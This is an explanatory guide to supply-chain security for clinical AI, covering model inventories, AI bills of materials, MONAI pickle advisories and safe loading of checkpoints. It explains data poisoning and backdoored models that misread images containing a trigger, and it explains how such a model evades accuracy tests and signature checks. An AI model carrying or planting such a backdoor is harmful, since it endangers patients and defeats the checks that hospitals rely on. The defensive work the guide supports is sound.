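# Supply-chain security for healthcare AI: model provenance, poisoned artefacts and MLSecOps

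## What a clinical AI system is made of and who supplies each part

A clinical AI system is software that uses a machine-learned model to help with patient care or running a hospital. Such systems estimate which inpatients are likely to deteriorate, outline organs on a CT scan, or draft a note from a recorded consultation. Even a hospital that develops its own model builds it with other people's software. The AI supply chain is everything from outside that the system depends on. Supply-chain security means identifying the outside parts and who made them, checking that nobody has tampered with them, and having a plan for when one turns out to be bad. Much of this work falls to application security (AppSec), the team that checks software for weaknesses before and after release. MLSecOps is the practice of building security checks into each stage of developing and running machine-learning systems.

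In the United States, hospitals most often get predictive AI from the company that sells them their electronic health record (EHR). *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI integrated with the EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% had models from their EHR developer, 52% had models from another company and 50% had models of their own. Those shares add up to 182%, so many hospitals must use models from two or three sources. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 31.5% of hospitals were early adopters of generative AI, which produces text or images, in 2024. Both sets of figures are two years old, and present use is probably higher.

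### The six components

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2025) guidance on AI and machine-learning supply chains divides the chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The centre published the guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Security agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it.

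For a chest X-ray triage product, the data are the labelled X-rays the model learned from. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, define data more broadly, as any information that shapes the output. By that definition, a hospital supplies data whenever a chatbot looks up its live admissions records. They also distinguish between those who create data, those who host it, those who compile it into a collection and those who train on it. For a dataset scraped from the web, these can be four different parties, and the one that compiles the collection may publish only a list of links. If a linked domain lapses and an attacker registers it, the next person to download the dataset receives whatever the attacker has put there.

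A model is what training produces, for example a network that marks which parts of a CT scan belong to the spleen. Vendors often use the word more broadly, and Sheh and Geappen point out that an outsider may not be able to tell whether a vendor's "model" is a single network or a subsystem of several networks and hand-written rules.

The software consists of training frameworks, libraries and the programs that deliver results to users. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that take a system from data collection through training to answering users. A clinical example is nibabel, a Python library that reads medical image files; an imaging model may need it to open scans.

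Infrastructure is the servers, storage and networks that the system runs on, such as the connection that passes each new X-ray from the hospital's image archive to a triage server. Hardware is mainly the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers most of the risks in these two components the same as those in ordinary IT. The main added risk is that AI accelerators come with their own drivers and firmware, which an attacker can target.

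Third-party services range from cloud storage to running the whole system. One example is a transcription service that turns the audio of a consultation into a draft note. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with a supplier that handles patient information this way, but the hospital can sign a BAA without learning whose model does the transcribing.

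A clinical system can also gain AI components that nobody ordered. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet that runs medical-record software. An update adds an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard, and the clinician typing into the chart may not realise that a model is supplying some of the words.

### Weights, configuration and code

A neural network is roughly a long sequence of multiplications and additions. Code specifies the sequence, and training sets the weights, which are the numbers used in the multiplications. Two models with identical code but different weights can do entirely different jobs. A reviewer can read the code to see whether it opens files or contacts a server, but reading millions of weights reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. A weight is only a number and cannot open a file by itself, but the file used to distribute the weights may also contain code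 that can.

That file, together with any configuration and accompanying code, is the model artefact. MONAI, an open-source framework for medical-imaging AI, has a packaging format that requires a weights file and a text file of metadata, which records the model's version, authors, task, software versions and the shape of its inputs and outputs. Optional files include a readme, a licence and copies of the model in other formats. MONAI's *example_spleen_segmentation* package is on Hugging Face, a public site where people download models and datasets. Its weights file is 19.3 MB, enough for about 4.8 million numbers at four bytes each, and its metadata file is less than 3 kB.

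The weights file in this format is a pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle can contain instructions that run during deserialization, when a program rebuilds the saved object in memory. Safetensors, an alternative format, stores only numbers and a description of them. Configuration files also need review because they can cause code to run. According to MONAI's *Model Bundle* documentation, a configuration entry can name a Python class or function for the program to call, and MONAI evaluates some other entries as Python expressions.

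The specification makes the source of the training data and the intended use optional. It also does not require a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes) or a signature (a cryptographic proof that a named party approved a file with a given hash). A valid package can therefore reach a hospital with no record of what data the model was trained on. MONAI's own sample metadata fills in the optional entries, naming a public spleen dataset and giving the intended use as "This is an example, not to be used for diagnostic purposes".

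### How a checkpoint reaches a hospital

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and developers often start further training from one instead of from nothing. Hugging Face alone holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The same model can be available from several places. For example, MONAI publishes its spleen model on Hugging Face as *spleen_ct_segmentation*, and the chip company NVIDIA offers it in its own catalogue as *MONAI spleen CT segmentation*. Two personal accounts on Hugging Face also hold copies of an early version, dnouri's *spleen_ct_segmentation* and katielink's *spleen_ct_segmentation_v0.1.0*. Nothing suggests that either copy is malicious, but dnouri's has the same model name as the official package, so a model's name alone doesn't show where a file came from. MONAI also provides a function that downloads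 and unpacks a package from a named source or any web address.

A vendor might download such a checkpoint, train it further on its own labelled scans (fine-tuning), perhaps convert the result to a faster format, wrap it in its own software and ship it under its own brand. Fine-tuning and conversion each produce a new file with a new hash, so the file a hospital installs no longer matches the checkpoint on the hub, and only the vendor's records connect the two. Provenance is the record of who made a model, from what, and how it reached its user. If someone reports the original checkpoint as malicious, a vendor that kept no provenance cannot tell whether its product was built from it.

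### Four ways a part can be bad

A model file can contain hostile code that runs when a user loads the model. An attacker adds the code when saving the file, then uploads the file to a hub. The code typically runs with the user's access rights, which on a radiology research workstation may extend to the image archive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research in which malicious files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. The defences are file formats that cannot hold code, loading settings that block it, and scanners that check model files for dangerous content before anyone loads them.

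A file may also not be what its label claims, because it is a look-alike upload, an altered copy or an old version under a new name. Comparing hashes shows whether the hospital's copy matches the publisher's, and checking a signature shows who approved it. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced or tested the artefact, so it gives part of the artefact's history. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, hashes and signatures confirm that a file matches its source but do not detect changes made before publication.

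A model is harder to catch when it loads cleanly and comes from the right publisher but behaves wrongly because of its training or because someone edited its weights. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It can cause a general loss of accuracy, a loss confined to one category of patient or finding, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored triage model would read ordinary X-rays correctly but miss a collapsed lung on images that contain the trigger. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and a backdoored model would do well on such an evaluation. It would also pass a scanner and a signature check if its publisher had signed it in a numbers-only format. The remaining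 checks are tests for hidden behaviour and evidence about the training data, and neither gives the yes-or-no answer that a hash comparison does.

The software around a model can be compromised even when the model is sound. In 2024, users of a published AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it after a supply-chain compromise, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Attackers also publish packages under names similar to those of popular ones. Application security (AppSec) teams know these problems from ordinary software. They verify packages before installing them and keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's software components, to check against lists of known vulnerabilities. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, data and AI services to the list.

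### What the hospital can inspect

Which of these checks a hospital can run for itself depends mostly on how it obtained the system.

| | Hosted service | Vendor product or medical device | Model built in-house from open components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | None: they stay on the supplier's computers | Some, if the product runs on site and the contract allows examination | All |
| Surrounding software | Only what connects the hospital to the service | The installed package, to the extent the vendor opens it | All |
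| Behaviour | Outputs for the inputs the hospital sends | Outputs on the hospital's own patients | Outputs, plus tests on the weights themselves |
| Training data | Supplier's statements | Supplier's statements and any public regulatory summary | The hospital's own fine-tuning data, and the publisher's statements for the rest |
| Changes to the model | Supplier can make them without the hospital seeing | Arrive with vendor updates | Hospital decides when |

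A hospital that uses a hosted service cannot hash or scan any part of it, and may not know which model answered. Sheh and Geappen consider a hospital that buys a chatbot to advise its doctors. The chatbot normally uses a medical model but silently switches to a generic one when the medical one is unavailable. Sheh and Geappen recommend that the hospital forbid silent switching and require a visible notice. They also note that most makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) allow little or no tracing of their own suppliers. Knowing the model's name and version at least lets the hospital watch for announcements of problems.

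Regulators review AI products that count as medical devices, but the public record of that review may contain little about a model's provenance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA AI Search* (2026) retrieved the documents for all 1,247 devices on the FDA's list in July 2025 and found the full submission, with proprietary information redacted, for about 1% of them and a summary for the rest. These summaries can omit basic details. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found a study sample size for 46.7% and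 patient demographics for 4.5%. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) notes that earlier audits also found gaps in the details of model development. A hospital should not rely on the public record to find out which checkpoint a vendor started from.

Much hospital AI never reaches the FDA because federal law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a device. Chang and colleagues found that the fastest-growing uses were simplifying billing, which rose from 36% to 61% of hospitals using predictive AI in one year, and scheduling, which rose from 51% to 67%.

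The vendor may also know little about the components its own suppliers provide. A company that builds on someone else's model may find it difficult to know how the model works, according to MedTech Dive. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative-AI device, but in August it issued a discussion paper on how it might regulate them, with comments due by October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the agency's position that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even if it uses a third party's foundation model. The FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates of that model.

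An in-house model is the most open of the three arrangements and leaves the hospital with the most work. *Deep Learning Models for Abdominal CT Organ Segmentation in Children* (Somasundaram, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes models from Cincinnati Children's Hospital that outline the liver, spleen and pancreas on children's CT scans. The team released the best one as an open MONAI package. The paper reports that the internal test scans included no abnormal livers or spleens, and it excludes adult-only use without fine-tuning. A hospital that downloads the package can examine every file in it if it has staff to do so, but it still depends on the makers' documentation for information about the training scans. IT staff were accountable for evaluating predictive AI at only 41% of the hospitals in the federal survey, a smaller share than for any other group the survey named.

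### Two invented cases

In case A, a hospital buys a chest X-ray triage product that flags suspected collapsed lungs and moves those images to the top of the radiologist's list. The product has 510(k) clearance, runs on a server in the hospital's data centre, and receives updates from the vendor over a remote connection. The vendor built it by fine-tuning an image model it had downloaded from a hub two years earlier. When the contract arrives for signature, the hospital has the vendor's brochure, a draft BAA and the public FDA summary, and nobody there knows about the downloaded model.

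In case B, the same hospital's imaging group wants to measure organ volumes from abdominal CT scans. An engineer downloads an open segmentation checkpoint from a hub and fine-tunes it on several hundred of the hospital's own scans. The results are good enough that the radiologists ask to use the model routinely, so it goes to AppSec, which runs a release pipeline with gates, or checks that an artefact must pass before it can proceed. None of the gates was designed for model files. By then the engineer has already loaded the checkpoint, a pickle file, on a workstation with access to the image archive.

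## Listing the models, data and software inside a system

A hospital cannot check a part it does not know it has, such as the downloaded checkpoint behind the triage product in case A. In case B, only one engineer knows which file the CT model came from. An inventory would solve this by listing every AI system in use, with the models, data, software and suppliers behind each one, in a form a program can search.

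### Finding the AI already in use

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the US government on threats to the sector, sets out a four-step method in its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). First, the hospital decides what counts as AI. Staff then interview department heads, map each system's data flows and hosting, and rate how serious a failure would be. The council gives sepsis prediction and dosing as examples of High risk and staffing prediction as an example of Medium, while the rating for billing varies.

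Department heads can report only the tools they know about. The council warns that hospitals often acquire AI without buying it, through an automatic update, a firmware upgrade or a new feature in something they already own. The search therefore also needs clinical engineering's list of medical devices, vendors' release notes, and network logs of connections to AI services. The hospital can also use the logs to find staff who paste text into public chatbots. A search of research workstations for common model file types would have found the checkpoint in case B before the radiologists asked to use it.

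An update can make the list wrong, so the hospital needs a routine for keeping it current. One simple option is to add a question to the form that IT staff already fill in before installing an update, asking whether the release adds or replaces an AI feature. The council assigns the search to IT asset management, security and clinical engineering, and makes the chief information officer accountable for it.

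### Tracing each system to its suppliers

The company that sells a clinical AI tool is usually one of several behind it. The council wants hospitals to ask about six layers of each system, whether they are buying it or already running it. The last column below gives invented answers for case A.

| Layer | What to ask | Case A, after asking the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Which model does the product build on? Does the vendor reach it over the internet, license it or download it openly? | An image model the vendor downloaded from a hub two years ago |
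| Fine-tuning | Who did it, where, and on what data? | The vendor's staff, on X-rays from three hospitals; a contractor labelled them |
| Where it runs | On whose computers, and in what location? | A server in the hospital's data centre |
| Data sources | What feeds the system, and do third parties supply any of it? | The hospital's image archive |
| Connections | What software links it to clinical systems? | An open-source program that receives images from the archive |
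| Suppliers' suppliers | Whom does the vendor itself depend on? | A cloud company that hosts the updates |

The hospital already knew where the product ran and which images it read. From the other answers, it learned of four parties it had never considered: the checkpoint's publisher, the labelling contractor, the open-source program's developers and the cloud company. The cloud company matters as much as the checkpoint's publisher because anyone who controls the update server can replace the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) has a longer list of questions for vendors.

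### What the bill of materials should record

For High and Critical risk systems, the council says that hospitals should require an AIBOM from the vendor, with a new one for each material release. It should record:

- the name, version and provider of each foundation model
- a summary of where the fine-tuning data came from, including geographic origin and the basis for consent
- third-party libraries, frameworks and development kits, with versions
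- external services that the system calls
- the hosting provider and region
- sub-processors and the vendor's own suppliers
- known limitations, ways the system fails, and situations in which staff should not use it

The guide is voluntary, so a hospital that wants an AIBOM will usually have to make it a condition of purchase.

The list does not include a hash, so an AIBOM that follows it may not show whether a warning about one file applies to another with the same name. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) included a hash in the minimum elements it published for AI in May 2026. The model entries also cover lineage, meaning the model from which the producer derived this one, by fine-tuning or otherwise. The dataset entries cover origin, collection and labelling methods, a hash, and whether the data include sensitive material such as medical records. This guidance is voluntary too, and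 it will probably change as AI does, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI.

The current baseline for software in general is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in July with 17 partner organisations. It replaces a 2021 version and adds a hash and a licence for each component. It applies to AI software but has no AI-specific fields, and CISA refers readers to the G7 document for those. It also allows an SBOM to omit files that are not code. A weights file in a numbers-only format is arguably not code, so a vendor could meet the minimum with an SBOM that doesn't mention the model. A hospital should therefore ask for both the SBOM and the AI elements.

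### CycloneDX and SPDX

CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both open standards that people and programs can read. CycloneDX has had a machine-learning section, the ML-BOM, since version 1.5 in 2023. SPDX added separate AI and Dataset profiles in version 3.0 in 2024. The international standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962, dates from 2021 and covers an earlier version that lacks these profiles. A valid SPDX file may therefore have no fields for most of the information about models and datasets.

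| | CycloneDX ML-BOM | SPDX 3.0 AI and Dataset profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card for task, architecture, datasets, performance and limitations | An AI package with fields for model type, training, performance measures, limitations and safety risk |
| Datasets | A component of type "data", or an entry inside the model card | A dataset package with fields for collection method, size, known bias and personal information |
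| Lineage | A "pedigree" entry listing the models this one came from | Typed links between entries, such as "trained on" and "descendant of" |
| Hashes | Optional for any component | Optional for any entry |

Both formats can record the information the council and the G7 group ask for, so the choice between them matters less than whether the vendor fills in the fields and the hospital's tools can read them. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format but to refuse deprecated versions for new software. Hashes are optional in both formats, so a file can pass a format check without them.

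### A sample for case B

In case B the hospital is the developer, so it has to write the AIBOM itself. A short CycloneDX version might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
    "component": { "type": "application", "name": "ct-organ-volumes", "version": "0.3" }
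  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "organ-seg-local",
      "version": "0.3",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5d1f...a07c" } ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [ {
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "example-lab/abdomen-ct-seg",
          "version": "c41e9b2",
          "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e83a...19d4" } ],
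          "properties": [ { "name": "file-format", "value": "pickle" } ]
        } ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [ { "ref": "local-ct-2026" } ] },
        "considerations": { "technicalLimitations": [ "Not tested on children" ] }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "local-ct-2026",
      "name": "Abdominal CT scans, January to June 2026",
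      "version": "1"
    },
    { "type": "library", "name": "nibabel", "version": "5.3.2", "purl": "pkg:pypi/nibabel@5.3.2" }
  ]
}
```

A real file would list many more libraries. Each entry helps someone responding to a problem in a different way:

| Entry | What it lets a responder do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the hospital's model | Find every computer that holds this exact file |
| Ancestor's name, version and hash | Tell whether a warning about a checkpoint on the hub concerns this model |
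| File format of the ancestor | See that loading it could have run code, so the workstation needs checking as well as the model |
| Dataset | Identify which patients' scans shaped the model |
| Library and its "purl" (a standard package address) | Match the library automatically against lists of known vulnerabilities |
| Technical limitations | Judge whether a wrong result is a known weakness or a possible sign of tampering |

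The ancestor's hash is the easiest entry to lose, because the hospital can compute it only if the engineer kept the original download. Downloading the checkpoint again may not help, as the publisher may have replaced it.

### How complete generated AIBOMs are

Tools can produce much of this inventory automatically, but they depend on what publishers have written down. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran one such tool, the open-source OWASP AIBOM Generator, on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool reads a model's public repository, writes a CycloneDX file and scores the file out of 100 based on the fields the tool could fill. The mean score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. Model-card fields, which cover matters such as training data, evaluation and limitations, averaged 19.5%. About 39% of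 the files named a dataset and 73% gave a licence.

Every file received the full 20 points for required fields, which inflates the total score because these fields mostly identify the document itself, such as by serial number and format version. The metadata score probably makes the total too low. The tool gave almost every model the same 40% for metadata, filling the same two of five fields each time. That looks more like a limit of the tool than the same omission by tens of thousands of publishers. The 39% for datasets is probably the more useful figure for a hospital.

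None of these figures measures accuracy, so a file that lists the wrong training dataset scores as well as one that lists the right one. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 files by hand, but only to confirm that they had recorded the tool's scores correctly.

If the engineer in case B ran this tool on the original checkpoint, the result would probably identify the model and its licence but leave the training data blank. It would contain nothing about the hospital's own fine-tuning. Erfan and colleagues also describe AIBoMGen, which writes a signed AIBOM during training and records the datasets, software environment and hashes. That would cover the fine-tuning but not the checkpoint's earlier history.

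### Several tools on one base model

Once each entry names its base model, the hospital can look for concentration risk, the chance that one failure affects many systems. Suppose the hospital in cases A and B also uses four text tools. Model M is a fictional large language model whose maker runs it as a service and licenses copies to other companies.

| Tool | Supplier | Base model | Where the model runs |
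|---|---|---|---|
| Visit-note drafting | Vendor 1 | M, version 2 | Model maker's service |
| Discharge summaries | Vendor 2 | M, version 2 | Model maker's service |
| Replies to patient messages | EHR developer | M, version 2, fine-tuned | Cloud company Q |
| Billing codes | Vendor 3 | M, version 1, fine-tuned | Cloud company Q |
| Chest X-ray triage | Vendor 4 | Image checkpoint from a hub | Hospital's own server |

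A list of contracts shows five tools from five suppliers and no obvious concentration. Adding each tool's base model to the list shows that four of the five depend on the same model, M.

A failure affects different tools depending on where it happens. If someone finds a backdoor in version 2 of M, the first three tools are exposed. The EHR developer's copy has a different hash after fine-tuning, but the hospital should treat it as affected until tests suggest otherwise. Billing runs on version 1, so the hospital has to ask the model maker whether the two versions share training data. If the model maker's service goes down, visit notes and discharge summaries stop but patient replies continue. An outage at cloud company Q stops patient replies and billing. X-ray triage keeps running in all three cases.

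When several tools share a foundation model, losing it can have a worse clinical effect than the number of affected tools suggests. The same doctors may rely on one tool for visit notes and another for discharge summaries, and the fallback plan for losing one may assume that the other still works. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends recording which foundation model underlies each application, assessing the clinical effect of losing it, and planning for related systems to fail at the same time. It also recommends that quarterly board reports include how many clinical systems depend on the same model or vendor. The council suggests diversifying where that is clinically and operationally feasible. Adding a tool from a different vendor does not protect against the loss of a model if both tools run on it.

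### Withheld, undeclared and out-of-date entries

Vendors may refuse to describe their training data because they consider it proprietary. The council expects this and advises hospitals to decide how detailed a summary they need to assess the risk. For case A, a useful minimum might be whether any images came from public collections, which ones, and who labelled them. The hospital would then know if a public warning about one of those collections was relevant to its system, without seeing the vendor's private data.

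CISA wants SBOM authors to state whether a missing entry is unknown or withheld. If someone reports that a dataset is poisoned, a vendor that withheld the dataset's name can still check its own records, but nobody can check if the vendor never knew the name. CISA also says an organisation may treat an SBOM as incomplete when its author withholds essential component data.

A bill of materials lists only what its author declared. CISA wants hospitals to be able to rule out a newly reported vulnerability when the SBOM doesn't list the affected component, but that works only if the list is complete. For ordinary software, CISA suggests using binary analysis tools, which examine the finished program, to detect missing components. A hash can't reveal what is missing from the declared lineage of a fine-tuned model. A signed AIBOM can also be wrong, because the vendor may have been mistaken about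 where its model came from.

The supplier of a hosted service can change the model the day after sending the list. CISA notes that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer, and suggests that customers could retrieve snapshots through an API instead. Without this, the hospital should date each supplier's answer and ask again whenever the service announces a new version.

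## Loading model files without running hidden code

The checkpoint's file format and the function the engineer in case B used to load it determine whether hostile code could have run. A hospital can control both.

### How a pickle runs code

A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python includes a small interpreter that carries them out in order. The interpreter keeps its working values in a pile called a stack. One instruction adds a number or a piece of text to the stack, another combines the top few values into a list, and a stop instruction returns the top value.

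Most instructions only assemble data. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds that matter for security. Import instructions fetch a Python function or class by name. Invoke instructions call it, using values from the stack as inputs. Alter instructions change an existing object, which may belong to the running program rather than the model.

Ordinary checkpoints need these instructions. To restore a layer's weights, a PyTorch checkpoint imports a function that builds a tensor (a grid of numbers) and calls it with the grid's dimensions. An attacker can use the same kinds of instruction to import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command of their choice, and the interpreter carries these out in the same way.

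The hidden code runs while the file is loading, so a check on the loaded object comes too late to stop it. If the file also contains a complete working model, the engineer sees a normal load and sensible results.

A pickle may also be inside another file. PyTorch's usual checkpoint is a ZIP archive with a pickle in it, and NVIDIA NeMo checkpoints are TAR archives that contain one. Qin and colleagues found pickles in 9.3% of popular recent Hugging Face repositories. They also examined 1,266 files that had suspicious extensions but no scan result on the site. Of these, 685 needed a pickle to load and 580 did not. Staff therefore need to look inside a file to find out whether it contains a pickle.

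### The MONAI advisories

MONAI shows how hard it is to remove unsafe loading from a large library. In September 2025, two of its flaws entered the public CVE catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Both had a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and affected every version up to 1.5.0.

OSV's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, reports unsafe checkpoint loading in MONAI. One part of the package called PyTorch's loading function with `weights_only=True`, which limits a pickle to a short list of permitted functions, but other parts, including some that load checkpoints, did not. The setting protects only the call that uses it, so the other calls were unprotected. The entry describes the risk of loading a downloaded checkpoint for further training, as the engineer did in case B.

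The other flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025), was in a function named `pickle_operations`, which unpickled without any checks the contents of dictionary entries whose names ended in a particular suffix. Anyone who could get such an entry into the data could therefore run code, even without a model file.

MONAI 1.5.1 fixed both flaws. MONAI's *What’s new in 1.5.1* lists the two advisories among its security fixes, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) links to the code change. OSV last modified its entries for the flaws in July 2026, but their descriptions still include the sentence "no known fixed versions are available", which dates from publication. A person who reads the description would conclude that there is no fix, although a program that reads the version data in the same entries would treat 1.5.1 as unaffected, because they give 1.5.0 as the last affected release. In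 vuln.today's *Monai CVE-2025-58756* (2025), an AI-written analysis reports no patch, but the package list gives 1.5.1 as the fix.

The project's own advisories are a better source, but they can also be wrong. In April 2026 an advisory warned about `algo_from_pickle`, a function that loads saved models from Auto3DSeg, MONAI's tool for building segmentation models automatically. According to GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026), the advisory pointed to release 1.5.2, but MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.2* lists only one security fix, for a different advisory.

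A later advisory, which the security company Kodem reproduces in *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, reports that nobody had edited the file containing the function since July 2024. All three unpickling calls were still in version 1.5.2. The supposed fix concerned an unrelated flaw in how MONAI unpacks archives. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting monai package* (2026), a commercial database entry from April, correctly listed no fixed version, although the project had claimed a fix.

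Version 1.6.0 did fix it. MONAI's *What’s new in 1.6.0* reports that Auto3DSeg now saves its models as JSON, a plain-text data format. The old functions raise an error unless someone sets the environment variable `MONAI_ALLOW_PICKLE` to 1, according to SecureLayer7's *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)*. AppSec should check that no server sets it.

| Advisory | Where the unsafe step was | Fixed in |
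|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-58756 | Checkpoint loading outside the package code | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2025-58757 | Function that unpickles marked dictionary entries | 1.5.1 |
| GHSA-qxq5-qhx6-94qw | Saved Auto3DSeg models | 1.6.0 |
| GHSA-wg9g-w2j2-8pgr | Reader for NumPy arrays | 1.6.0 |
| GHSA-rghg-q7wp-9767 | Configuration text passed to the command line | 1.6.0 |

The severity scores don't help much in deciding which of these to fix first. The Auto3DSeg flaw scores 7.8 and CVE-2025-58757 scores 8.8, mainly because the first assessment assumes an attacker with local access and the second assumes one on a network. A hospital that downloads files from a hub brings the attacker's file onto its own computer, so it should treat the two as about equally serious.

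### Comparing the defences

There are four common ways to avoid running a pickle's hidden code, or to limit the harm if it runs.

| Defence | What it blocks | What it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only format, such as safetensors | Code inside the weights file | Checkpoints that store Python objects as well as numbers | Code shipped alongside the weights; harmful weights |
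| PyTorch's weights-only loading | Functions outside a permitted list | Models that need custom classes | Flaws in the loader; programs that turn the setting off |
| Conversion on an isolated machine | The original pickle reaching working computers | Anything in the checkpoint that the new format cannot hold | Tampering by code that runs during conversion |
| Sandboxed loading | The code's access to networks, records and passwords | Models that need that access to work | False results; escape from the sandbox |

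### Safetensors

A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes hold a number, the length of the header. The header is JSON text that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the weights. The header for a tiny file with two tensors might look like this:

```json
{
  "__metadata__": { "source": "example-lab/abdomen-ct-seg" },
  "layer1.weight": {
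    "dtype": "F32",
    "shape": [32, 1, 3, 3, 3],
    "data_offsets": [0, 3456]
  },
  "layer1.bias": {
    "dtype": "F32",
    "shape": [32],
    "data_offsets": [3456, 3584]
  }
}
```

The first tensor has 32 × 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 864 numbers of four bytes each, or 3,456 bytes, which matches its start and end positions. The loader can check this arithmetic for every tensor before reading any weights. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so even an attacker's file can only supply numbers and text.

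A safetensors file cannot rebuild a model by itself. The hospital needs separate code that defines the network and matches the file's tensor names and shapes. Some checkpoints also save the state of an interrupted training run, including Python objects that safetensors cannot store. MONAI's package format requires a pickle, so an engineer who switches to safetensors has to change how the package loads its weights.

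Qin and colleagues also class GGUF, a common format for language models, as data-only. They put Protocol Buffers, a general data format, in the same group. ONNX is based on Protocol Buffers and stores a network's weights along with its structure, which it represents as a list of standard operations.

### Weights-only loading in PyTorch

PyTorch's weights-only setting still reads a pickle, but with a different interpreter that permits only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and simple data. If loading the file requires anything else, it stops with an error. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that the setting would become the default in version 2.6, after warnings that began with 2.4. It mentions an attack by a ByteDance intern as a recent example of what pickles make possible. PyTorch released version 2.6 in January 2025. In case A, the vendor downloaded its checkpoint about three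 months before that, when loading it with the default setting would have run any code in the file. The hospital should ask the vendor how it loaded the checkpoint.

CVE-2025-32434, a serious flaw published in April 2025, allowed a crafted file to run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch 2.6 fixed it. MONAI's fix for its own checkpoint loading relies on this setting, so upgrading MONAI while keeping an old PyTorch could leave the hospital exposed. MONAI 1.6.0 officially supports only PyTorch 2.8 onwards, but according to its release notes older versions will probably still work, so the upgrade may not require replacing an old copy.

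Restricted loaders also reject harmless models. In an evaluation cited by Qin and colleagues, PickleBall, a research tool that limits which functions a pickle can use, failed to load 51 of 252 benign models, including 36 of 51 from YOLO, a family of object-detection models. Some of these models rebuild their detection layers with general-purpose Python functions that an attacker could also use. PyTorch's failure rate may differ, but the same problem applies, because every function a loader permits is also available to an attacker.

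The most likely failure is probably that someone turns the setting off. A program can override the default by passing `weights_only=False`, and an engineer may do the same when a file is rejected and a deadline is close. AppSec can search the hospital's code and installed libraries for that text. That search would miss unsafe calls that do not go through PyTorch, such as the one in Auto3DSeg, so it should also cover direct calls to Python's pickle functions.

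### Conversion and sandboxing

If the restricted loader rejects a checkpoint that the hospital needs, an engineer can convert it in a new virtual machine with no network connection, patient data or passwords. The engineer loads the checkpoint there without the restrictions, saves the tensors as safetensors, copies out only that file and deletes the machine.

Hostile code in the checkpoint will still run during this process. It could save a different file, such as another pickle, under the output file's name, so the hospital should open the output only with the safetensors library, which will raise an error if the file is in another format. The code could also alter the weights before the engineer saves them. Comparing the converted model's results with published ones on a few known scans would catch a clumsy change, but not a backdoor.

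Some models lose a component they need during conversion. The hospital can instead keep the pickle and, every time the model runs, load it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. For the organ-volume model in case B, the sandbox needs to let in one CT scan and let out a short list of measurements, with no internet connection. Hostile code could still run there and change the measurements. It might also do nothing until a certain date, so a week without suspicious behaviour in a sandbox is weak evidence that a file is safe.

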